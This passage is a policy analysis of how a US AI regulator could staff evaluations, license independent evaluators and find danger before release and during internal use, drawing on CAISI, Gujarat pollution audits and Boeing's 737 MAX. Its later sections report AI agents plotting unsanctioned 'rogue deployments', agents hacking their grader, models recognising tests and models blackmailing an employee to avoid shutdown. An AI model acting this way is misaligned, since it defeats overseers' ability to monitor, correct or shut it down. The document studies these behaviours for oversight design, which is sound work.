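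The British institute also gets better access to models than its lack of legal powers would suggest. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. The EU's AI Office had no such access, and its enforcement powers did not begin until August. But even the British testers receive no information about how developers train their models. Transformer found that the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none from CAISI. This is some evidence that the British institute finds more vulnerabilities, though CAISI may have reported problems privately.

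Computing power is a smaller constraint than staff, because running a finished model costs much less than training one. IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year, including roughly $6 million for computing. British researchers can also use public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI, which the government launched in Bristol in July 2025, according to DSIT, the science department that runs the institute. In 2025, the European Commission sought contractors to help it test models for severe risks, at a cost of about €9 million.

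CAISI lost much of its leadership in 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Paul Christiano, who led the centre's safety work, left at about the same time. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is now also CAISI's acting director.

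The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and has stopped publishing its research. Some people told ABC News that working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. But losing so many senior staff is hard for an office of about 30 people, and researchers who want to publish have less reason to join.

### How many evaluators would a regulator need?

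Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law covers five developers and each has six covered releases a year. The regulator then has 30 models to evaluate annually. If each evaluation takes ten people eight weeks, the total is 2,400 person-weeks. If each evaluator works 44 weeks a year, the regulator needs about 55 full-time evaluators.

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The 55 evaluators would therefore cost about $19 million a year, more than CAISI's entire current budget.

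If the number of releases doubled to 60 a year, the regulator would need about 109 evaluators, at a cost of $38 million. With only 55, it would have 40 person-weeks for each model instead of 80. It could test every model half as thoroughly, or test half of them properly and leave the rest in a queue that grew by 30 models a year. Even without an increase, a queue could form because developers often release models at about the same time. A staff of 55 can run five evaluations at once, so a sixth release in the same eight weeks would have to wait.

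Britain's record suggests that 30 full evaluations a year would be ambitious. Its institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by spring 2026, according to DSIT, or about 13 a year since its founding. The estimate of 55 also excludes the people who develop the tests. IFP's budget includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, compared with $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running the tests. But a minor model update might need only a few days of checking.

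### Money and hiring powers in the bills

The June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposed a large increase in CAISI's funding, with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. The centre could have carried unspent money over from one year to the next and charged large developers and licensed evaluators fees to recover its costs. The Secretary of Commerce could have hired technical experts outside the normal rules and paid them up to the vice president's salary of about $290,000. The draft would also have removed a limit of 15 on a category of experts that NIST can hire under special rules.

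These provisions had weaknesses. The $100 million had to support 27 listed duties, including work on labelling synthetic content and a list of occupations that need AI training. The section that created the centre, with its funding and hiring powers, would have expired three years after enactment, making the centre less attractive to recruits who would have to leave permanent jobs.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act left out the budget and the hiring powers, so the Under Secretary would have to ask for money each year and hire under the general rules.

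The House Science Committee's separate bill on CAISI would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on technical experts. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. The president's 2027 budget request is slightly higher, at $27 million, but officials prepared it before Anthropic announced Mythos.

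A budget of $20 million would pay for the 55 evaluators in the illustration and almost nothing else. With $100 million, the regulator could afford 109 evaluators and still have $62 million for designing tests, inspecting companies and writing rules. The June figure of $100 million therefore looks about right for a working regulator, while the committee's $20 million suits a small testing centre.

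### When an evaluation misses its deadline

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a time limit set by statute. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. If CAISI lacked the staff or computers to finish on time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

There is a reasonable case for this rule. Developers can't control how many people an agency hires, and without a deadline an administration could stop a release it disliked by never finishing the evaluation.

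The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI had the least capacity. In the illustration, if releases doubled and staffing stayed the same, about 30 models a year could be released without a full evaluation. A developer could also improve its chances of avoiding a full evaluation by releasing a model when its rivals did, or by answering the testers' questions slowly.

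American drug law once had a similar rule. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration acted. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Without her persistence, the company could have begun selling it. The drug caused thousands of birth defects abroad, and in 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the agency's approval.

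The institute suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. The regulator could start the review period once the developer had provided full access, screen every model in the first two weeks, and spend the remaining time on those that showed new dangerous abilities. If it needed longer, it could take one extension of perhaps 30 days after explaining in writing what it still had to test. This would protect developers from an endless review and give the regulator more time during busy periods. An extension would not help much if the regulator were short of staff all year, so Congress would still have to match the budget to the number of releases.

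### Three sets of rules in 180 days

The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its three sets of rules, and recruiting experts to write them could use up all of that time. Even the faster routes into federal service routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

If the office allowed 60 days for public comments and took 45 days to answer them, it would have 75 days left to recruit a team and draft all three sets. White House review of a significant rule can take another 90 days, which would put the office past its deadline even if recruiting and drafting took no time.

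The June draft's timetable was also tight. The Secretary of Commerce would have had 60 days to establish the centre and three more months to appoint a director. A director appointed on the last permitted day would have had about a month to set up confidential channels for incident and risk reports.

Rules for safety frameworks and reports are relatively easy to write because officials could adapt California's law and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The Institute for Security and Technology considers such disclosure duties the easiest part of OpenAI's blueprint for a government to set up. Rules for licensing evaluators are much harder because hardly any organisations are qualified. Congress could keep the 180-day deadline for the framework rules and allow perhaps 18 months for licensing. It could also let the office issue interim rules immediately and take comments afterwards.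 Interim rules would be rough, but they would give developers something to follow.

### Borrowing, hiring and paying experts

Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the government for a fixed period, could bring in experts who don't want a civil service career. The main American scheme lets agencies share the cost with universities and nonprofits, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Agencies can appoint company staff as consultants, but consultants are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do.

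Shares in AI companies are another obstacle to recruitment. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026, according to The New York Times. Few people would give up the chance of such a gain for a six-month posting.

Security clearances delay secondments further. The Institute for Law & AI reports that a Secret clearance typically takes several months and the highest levels can take more than a year. Much of this work requires clearances that only citizens can obtain, which rules out a significant share of the AI experts living in the United States.

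IFP's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps of experts who already have security clearances, train together and could join the government within days of a crisis. A reserve suits incident investigation better than routine evaluation, which needs the same people week after week. Other agencies could lend staff for routine work, though IFP regards this as a stopgap.

OpenAI's blueprint recommends hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the federal programme that subsidises chip factories. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that these would speed up recruitment, but they would not close the pay gap. Even the US vice president's salary is far below the multimillion-dollar packages that many British testers gave up.

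Better job conditions might help with staffing as much as a modest pay rise. CAISI's job notice for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* already uses a fast hiring route for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", and appointments can last up to four years. But new employees may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless they receive written certification that keeping them advances the public interest. Congress could exempt technical staff from that rule at almost no cost.

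### Fees, secure facilities and shared testing

Fees could pay for most of the evaluations without burdening large developers. In the illustration, each evaluation costs about $640,000, so a developer with six releases a year would owe about $3.8 million, while Alder, the fictional market leader, spends $14 billion a year on AI. Charging for each evaluation might tempt companies to describe new models as minor updates, which is another reason to prefer a yearly levy.

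Some weapons tests draw on classified information, so the regulator needs secure computers as well as cleared staff. It also needs agreements under which intelligence agencies will share what they know. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that no usable agreements of this kind exist yet, and thinks creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence. Using the Department of Energy's laboratories would probably be quicker than building a new facility.

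Countries can also divide the testing. CAISI and the British institute have already agreed to share research and model testing. If the British institute took on ten of the 30 evaluations in the illustration, the American regulator would need about 18 fewer evaluators. But the British institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. An American regulator that based an order on a British test would have to defend the method in court, so it would need the underlying data as well as the conclusion.

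### The regulator's own use of AI

AI could save evaluators more time than any of these remedies. The British anthrax test already depended on automated prompts, and OpenAI expects in its blueprint that outside assessors will use AI too. The British institute has found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI can carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled hacker, who would need about 20 hours. Models that skilled can also run tests, read transcripts and sort incident reports. If they halved the human time needed for each evaluation, 55 people could handle 60 releases.

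A regulator that used AI models to test other models would have to check their work carefully. The most capable models come from the companies it supervises, and a developer whose model was graded by a rival's could complain of bias. A model might also miss the same problems as the one it was testing. Officials could compare the results of models from several developers and recheck a random sample by hand.

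Administrative law limits how far officials can delegate to AI. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to consult the public on binding rules and give reasons for each change. Officials could use a model to summarise thousands of comments, but they would still have to answer the important ones. A court could strike down the rule if the summary had left out a serious objection.

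The regulator needs to take similar care when it uses AI to prepare an order against a particular company. It should keep the version of the model it used, the instructions it gave and the model's output, so that a judge can see how officials reached their findings. The official whom Congress put in charge must still make the decision and be able to explain it without relying on the model's output. AI will therefore save much less time in rule-making and enforcement than in testing. A regulator that automates its tests may need more lawyers and inspectors to deal with the problems they find.

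## Using outside evaluators and keeping them independent

A regulator that can't hire enough evaluators can license private organisations to do much of the testing and auditing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on delegation for decades. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that taking back the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

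Private evaluators can pay more than the civil service and change their tests without waiting for a new rule. Obernolte and Trahan emphasise the evaluators' technical expertise in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *What They're Saying* from Lori Trahan's office, thinks federal third-party evaluation would build capacity quickly and give some insight into how companies use their models internally.

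### Compliance and acceptable risk

A developer can pass a compliance audit by following its own safety framework, but the remaining risk may still be unacceptable. Evaluators judge that risk in an adequacy assessment.

Suppose a framework requires a developer to ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons, and allows release if the model refuses at least 95% of them. An auditor can confirm from the logs that a model refused 192 and pass the developer. Someone judging whether the framework is adequate would also want to read the other eight answers, try rewording the questions, and ask whether 95% is a sensible threshold.

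The FRONTIER Act would require "large" developers to undergo a compliance audit and "very large" ones, such as the fictional market leader Alder, to undergo both checks.

The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This leaves evaluators a lot of discretion. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits but might help cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion. If an evaluator estimates the chance of that at 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and it fails. No existing test can settle a tenfold disagreement like this, so a developer that can choose its evaluator may be able to pick one whose estimate lets the model pass.

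Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, wants lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before they require one. He suggests drawing on standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That would help more with auditing compliance than with auditing adequacy, because ISO's main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation runs its AI work and sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

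### The FRONTIER Act's procedure

Under the July text published by Trahan's office, an organisation would apply for a licence by submitting a plan that describes its tests, how it would get developers to fix problems, how it would keep its methods up to date, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

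Existing very large developers would have to retain an evaluator within a year after the first evaluator with capacity for the work is licensed. If no evaluator qualified, the duty would never begin, so developers would have some reason to hope that licensing went slowly.

The evaluator could request unredacted records, interviews with staff, access to systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose only narrow security rules. The evaluator would have to report any serious limit on what it could examine. The assessment would cover internal use as well as released models.

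Evaluators would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for a developer to get a finished report softened before officials see it. If a report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to tell the evaluator what it planned to fix. The evaluator would then have a week to judge whether the fixes were adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send that judgement to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report. If new information later overturned a favourable finding, the evaluator would have seven days to say so.

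In an emergency, the evaluator would skip most of these steps. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. For lesser dangers, the developer must respond to the evaluator's recommendations, but the bill itself doesn't require the developer to adopt them. The Under Secretary might be able to require this through the licensing rules, which must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

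The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if it lost its independence, used obsolete methods or verified models whose safeguards turned out to be inadequate. In the last case, the evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception is a good rule because it gives evaluators a reason to document the problems they find.

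By contrast, the bill's immunity clause would let victims of a catastrophe caused by a model sue its licensed evaluator only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection is probably necessary, since few organisations would take on work that could bankrupt them after a single disaster. But an evaluator that was merely careless would risk little more than losing its licence.

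Congress's audit office would report each year on the number of licensed evaluators, their capacity, their independence from the industry and barriers to entry. The first report would be due a year after enactment. By then the Under Secretary might have licensed an evaluator, but probably no developer would yet be required to hire one, so the office would have little to examine.

### Regulatory markets and California's SB 813

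The FRONTIER Act resembles "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed for AI in 2019. They developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw their licences if they didn't achieve the outcomes. They would have more power than the FRONTIER Act's evaluators, because they would write detailed rules for their clients.

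California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary. In the bill's first version, a developer could have used its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in committee.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to be evaluated and would protect the evaluator, rather than the developer, from lawsuits. This arrangement is better than the one in SB 813, under which a certificate could have been worth a lot of money to a developer, giving it good reason to seek out the body most likely to grant one.

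A regulator has to check evaluators' work directly rather than judge it by results, because catastrophes are too rare to count. Fathom argues that the government can revoke a licence when an evaluator's work "does not hold up in the field". That could work well for driverless cars, where a regulator can count crashes. But if a lenient evaluator's client ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one. The evaluator would then have the same clean record as a strict competitor, and it could charge less.

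### How developers can shop for leniency

A developer can influence evaluators without bribery by replacing one that upsets it, because the others will notice. The pressure is greater in a small market. With only about five very large developers, an evaluator that had two as clients could lose half its income by upsetting one. Consulting contracts and the hope of a job at the company add to the pressure. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said lawmakers there are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors, preferably without expanding government.

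The July text has stronger independence rules for the yearly compliance audit than for licensed evaluators, whose judgement matters more. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The section on licensed evaluators contains no such rules and leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Even a strict rule on payment would not stop a developer from replacing an evaluator it found too demanding.

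Trahan's November revision would reportedly have the government assign evaluators to developers. A developer would keep some influence over its evaluator if, for instance, it could negotiate the fee.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict comes from factories in India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure emissions. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. But the average audit cost a plant about 24,000 rupees, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

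*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
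- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

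Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard, and many of these were just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when researchers compared the same firm's reports under each, which suggests that the incentives made the difference.

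The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from accurate readings, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and could have a plant's electricity cut off.

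The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed, but they give good reasons to think the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a side payment. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business, despite the checks. Random assignment alone would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

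### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the clearest parallel, since a developer that picks and pays its evaluator is in the same position as a Gujarati factory. The problem also occurs outside Indian industry. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Gujarat's old rules also suggest that limiting how long an auditor can serve one client is not enough to produce honest reports.

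Measurement carries over to AI much less well. The colleges that repeated the readings could use the same equipment at the same outlet, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. Nobody can check by repeating a measurement whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a regulator paid evaluators for agreeing with a second opinion, they might learn to guess what their colleagues would say. It would be safer to tie pay or licences only to results that someone can reproduce, such as a test score or whether a particular attack gets past a safeguard.

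Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, enough to replace a bad one easily. An AI regulator might have only three or four evaluators for five developers, and some may have worked for a developer's competitor.

The plants cut pollution because honest reports could lead to penalties. Under the July text, a critical assessment that found no imminent catastrophe might lead only to a written reply from the developer. More honest evaluations would then give the government better information but might not make the models safer.

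### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers can't reward leniency with repeat business | Few evaluators to draw from |
| Pooled payment | The developer no longer controls the fee | Officials may set the fee too low |
| Rotation | Relationships have less time to become cosy | Each new team must learn a complicated system |
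| Published ratings | Accurate evaluators gain a reputation | Developers can use the ratings to find lenient evaluators |
| Repeat checks | Officials can catch false or careless work | A second team needs the same sensitive access |
| Government evaluators | The evaluator has no client to please | Too few staff, and exposure to political pressure |

A combination of random assignment, pooled payment and repeat checks looks best, because it would remove the developer's influence and still give the evaluator a reason to work hard. The regulator could exclude evaluators with a conflict of interest, pick one of the rest at random and keep it for perhaps three years. Picking a new evaluator every year would waste months while each team learned how the company worked.

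The cost would be modest. A team of 20 evaluators at $350,000 each would cost $7 million a year per developer, or $35 million for five. Repeating a fifth of the work would add $7 million. If the five developers shared the $42 million equally, Alder would pay $8.4 million, or about 0.06% of its latest yearly spending on AI.

The July text would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Congress could strengthen this by requiring a different evaluator or government testers to repeat a random share of assessments.

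Regulators can also test the evaluators. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This is hard to arrange with factory smoke but fairly easy with AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A regulator could give a similar model to evaluators applying for a licence, and later retest those it licensed with new models. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so a good score would show only basic competence.

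Assigning evaluators to developers need not end the competition that supporters of regulatory markets expect to improve evaluators' methods. Evaluators could still compete for licences, and those that did best at finding planted flaws and on repeat checks could receive more assignments. They would be competing to satisfy the regulator instead of the developer. Assignment does give officials more power, and an administration could send a hostile evaluator to a company it disliked. That is a good reason to draw evaluators at random under published rules, which would make such abuse difficult, instead of letting officials choose.

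Government evaluators are suited to tests that need classified information about weapons, and they could do some of the repeat checks. Rules on later jobs would also help keep private evaluators independent. For instance, the person who signs an assessment could have to wait a year before working for that developer, as senior bank examiners generally must before working for a bank they examined.

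### Boeing's own certifiers

The FAA let Boeing's own employees certify much of the company's work. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose and managed the engineers who acted on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful at low speeds, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change or did not understand its significance. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

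A House committee found in 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about safety concerns and did not pass them to the FAA. It also cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the representatives who replied perceived possible "undue pressure". In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

Delegation had worked better in the decade before the crashes, when company employees did much of the certification and American airlines had an excellent safety record. It failed when the FAA relied on Boeing for a new, safety-critical system and did too little independent checking to notice that the design had changed.

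The FRONTIER Act avoids Boeing's most obvious conflict of interest because an evaluator could not be part of the developer it evaluates. However, while a developer must give the evaluator access "upon request", the section on evaluators does not require it to volunteer news of an important change. An evaluator could approve a model's safeguards without knowing that engineers had already replaced them. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to tell their evaluator about any significant change before it takes effect.

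The aviation reform that Congress passed in December 2020 also required the FAA to approve the people who act for it, protected their direct contact with agency staff, and allowed penalties for managers who interfere with their work. An AI law could similarly let an evaluator's staff speak to the regulator in private, and could penalize a developer that tried to stop them.

### The evaluator market in late 2026

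No AI evaluator has a federal licence yet, because no law provides for one. The best-known specialists are small organisations such as METR, which measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Large accounting firms also sell AI assurance, but they have more experience checking company procedures than uncovering dangerous abilities in models.

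The rules for judging an auditor are at an early stage too. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on standards for frontier audits, supported the FRONTIER Act but wanted some of its auditing provisions clarified, according to Lori Trahan's office. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act generally calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but it exempts a developer that searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Demand for auditors may now grow faster than supply, because the companies in the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

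Evaluators' access depends mostly on what developers agree to. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's written reasoning and received some background information from the company, which was better access than many evaluators had at the time. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that evaluators who can only send a model questions will miss problems that they could find by examining its weights and training records. The failure of Marks's fourth team, which could only query the model, supports this argument, though one team is a very small sample.

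The FRONTIER Act would replace these negotiated terms with a legal right to the material an evaluator needs. Evaluators would need both money and skill to use that right safely. An organisation that held copies of several companies' weights would be an attractive target for thieves, so most evaluations should probably happen on the developer's premises or in a secure government facility.

So few organisations are qualified that random assignment might at first mean choosing between two. Pooled payment and repeat checks by government testers would work even with a single licensed evaluator, so a new regulator could start with those measures and add random assignment once it had licensed three or four evaluators.

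## Finding danger before release and inside companies

Even scrupulous officials have little time to act on what they find if they first see a model a few days before customers do. By then, the developer's employees may have been using it for months.

### One model from plan to release

Suppose Alder, the invented market leader, plans its largest model yet. Pretraining runs from 1 March to 1 June. Employees start using an early version on 1 July, post-training finishes on 1 August, and Alder releases the model on 1 September. The table shows what a regulator could ask for along the way.

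| Point in the model's life | What the regulator could ask for | What it would learn | Warning before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January, before training | Notice of the run, with its size, dates, site and security plan | That a bigger model is coming, but not what it will be able to do | Seven months |
| Mid-April, during training | Tests on a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the unfinished model | Whether dangerous abilities are growing faster than expected | Four and a half months |
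| 1 July, start of internal use | A risk assessment, a list of what the model may do unsupervised, and monitoring records | How the model behaves in real work | Two months |
| 2 August, before release | Access to the finished model, with and without its safeguards | What it can do, and how easily users could get past the safeguards | One month |
| 31 December, regular risk report | An account of the risks from all the company's models | How the risks add up | None, as it arrives four months after release |

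A developer can give notice of a large training run with almost no extra work, because it has to reserve the chips months ahead anyway. In the European Union, a developer must already notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report planned runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would put large developers on a register, but officials wouldn't learn from it when the next large run starts.

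Officials can't judge from a notice whether the model will be dangerous, but they can book evaluators and check the developer's security before there are any weights to steal. Anthropic recently delayed pretraining partly to protect the weights better, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Checkpoint tests tend to understate a model's abilities. A half-trained model predicts text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so testers have to give it some quick post-training first. Checkpoints are more useful for finding out whether training rewarded bad behaviour. If a model starts hiding its mistakes halfway through training, testers can compare checkpoints from before and after and look for what changed. Apollo Research is about to try something like this at OpenAI, which has agreed to provide checkpoints, training data and records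 of changes during training, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Internal use

The best public evidence on internal use comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it in confidence how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

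That was a judgement, not a measurement, and it is almost nine months old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal OpenAI test, happened that summer.

METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is a more promising way to find misalignment than assessing one model when it goes on sale. METR does this work, so it has a stake in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. A company can make internal use much riskier without changing the model, for instance by letting agents edit the monitoring software or by reading fewer of the alerts.

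Current rules on internal use are limited. California's SB 53 has large developers send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report to the government on catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Under Anthropic's June framework, a six-monthly risk report would cover an internal model only if it was "substantially riskier" than the released ones. This would avoid needless paperwork, but the developer would decide which models qualify.

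A developer's safety framework may not fill the gap. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the framework the company wrote to comply with SB 53 has no binding provisions on internal use. A regulator could instead require frameworks to state at least what each model is allowed to do without approval, how many tasks it carries out, what share of them anyone checks, and how quickly a person reads an alert.

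Regular risk reports help most when an outsider can test their arguments. METR, for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a February risk report, saw a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. But the developer still writes the report. Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

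A fixed schedule can also miss the entire period when a model is used inside the company before release. If Alder's reports are due at the end of June and December, the first comes out a day before employees start using the new model and the second long after its release. An extra report whenever a company begins using a markedly stronger model would cover that period.

Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor, which would give evaluators time to study the new model. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait after training finishes, InfoCom reports. That is short, since a full evaluation took eight weeks in the earlier staffing illustration. If the longer wait began when Alder finished training on 1 August, it would end between 30 September and 30 October, after the model had gone on sale. Congress would have to decide whether Alder's customers,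 including rival developers, could use the model for AI research before Alder could.

### What capability tests can and cannot show

A test that gets a model to do something dangerous proves that it can, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave up too soon. Britain's AI Security Institute needed thousands of automated prompts to get an anthrax recipe from a chatbot this spring, and a team that stopped after 50 might have called it safe. Evaluators should therefore report how many attempts they made, how many hours they spent and what software they used. They should also test a version of the model with its refusals removed, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to.

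Models can also notice that they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out the testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. It probably noticed more often than that, since a model can notice without saying so. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside the model linked to suspecting that a scenario was fake. When they suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so this is not evidence of hidden malice, but tests may make a model's behaviour look better than it is in real use.

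By 2026 the problem had gone beyond models recognizing tests. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system grading their performance, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Records of ordinary internal work are a useful check on formal tests, because the model has less reason to think anyone is testing it.

Evaluators have no agreed measure for loss of control. They can count how many steps of a hacking attack a model completes, but they have no similar scale for its willingness to deceive its developer. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 the British institute criticised many tests of such "scheming" for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. In an Anthropic experiment, models threatened to blackmail a fictional employee who planned to shut them down, but only after the researchers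 had deliberately closed off the alternatives. The researchers replied that such experiments show what a model might do in the wrong circumstances. That is a fair defence, but a regulator also needs to know how often those circumstances arise, which the experiment doesn't measure.

Measuring automated AI research is no easier. Calvin's list of complaints includes a figure that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. An increase would be worth watching, but it wouldn't show how much faster research is going. If experiments already wait weeks for available chips, writing their code faster will save little time. For both risks, officials will mostly have to judge a developer's written argument by looking at several imperfect measures and how they change over time.

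### The rule of three

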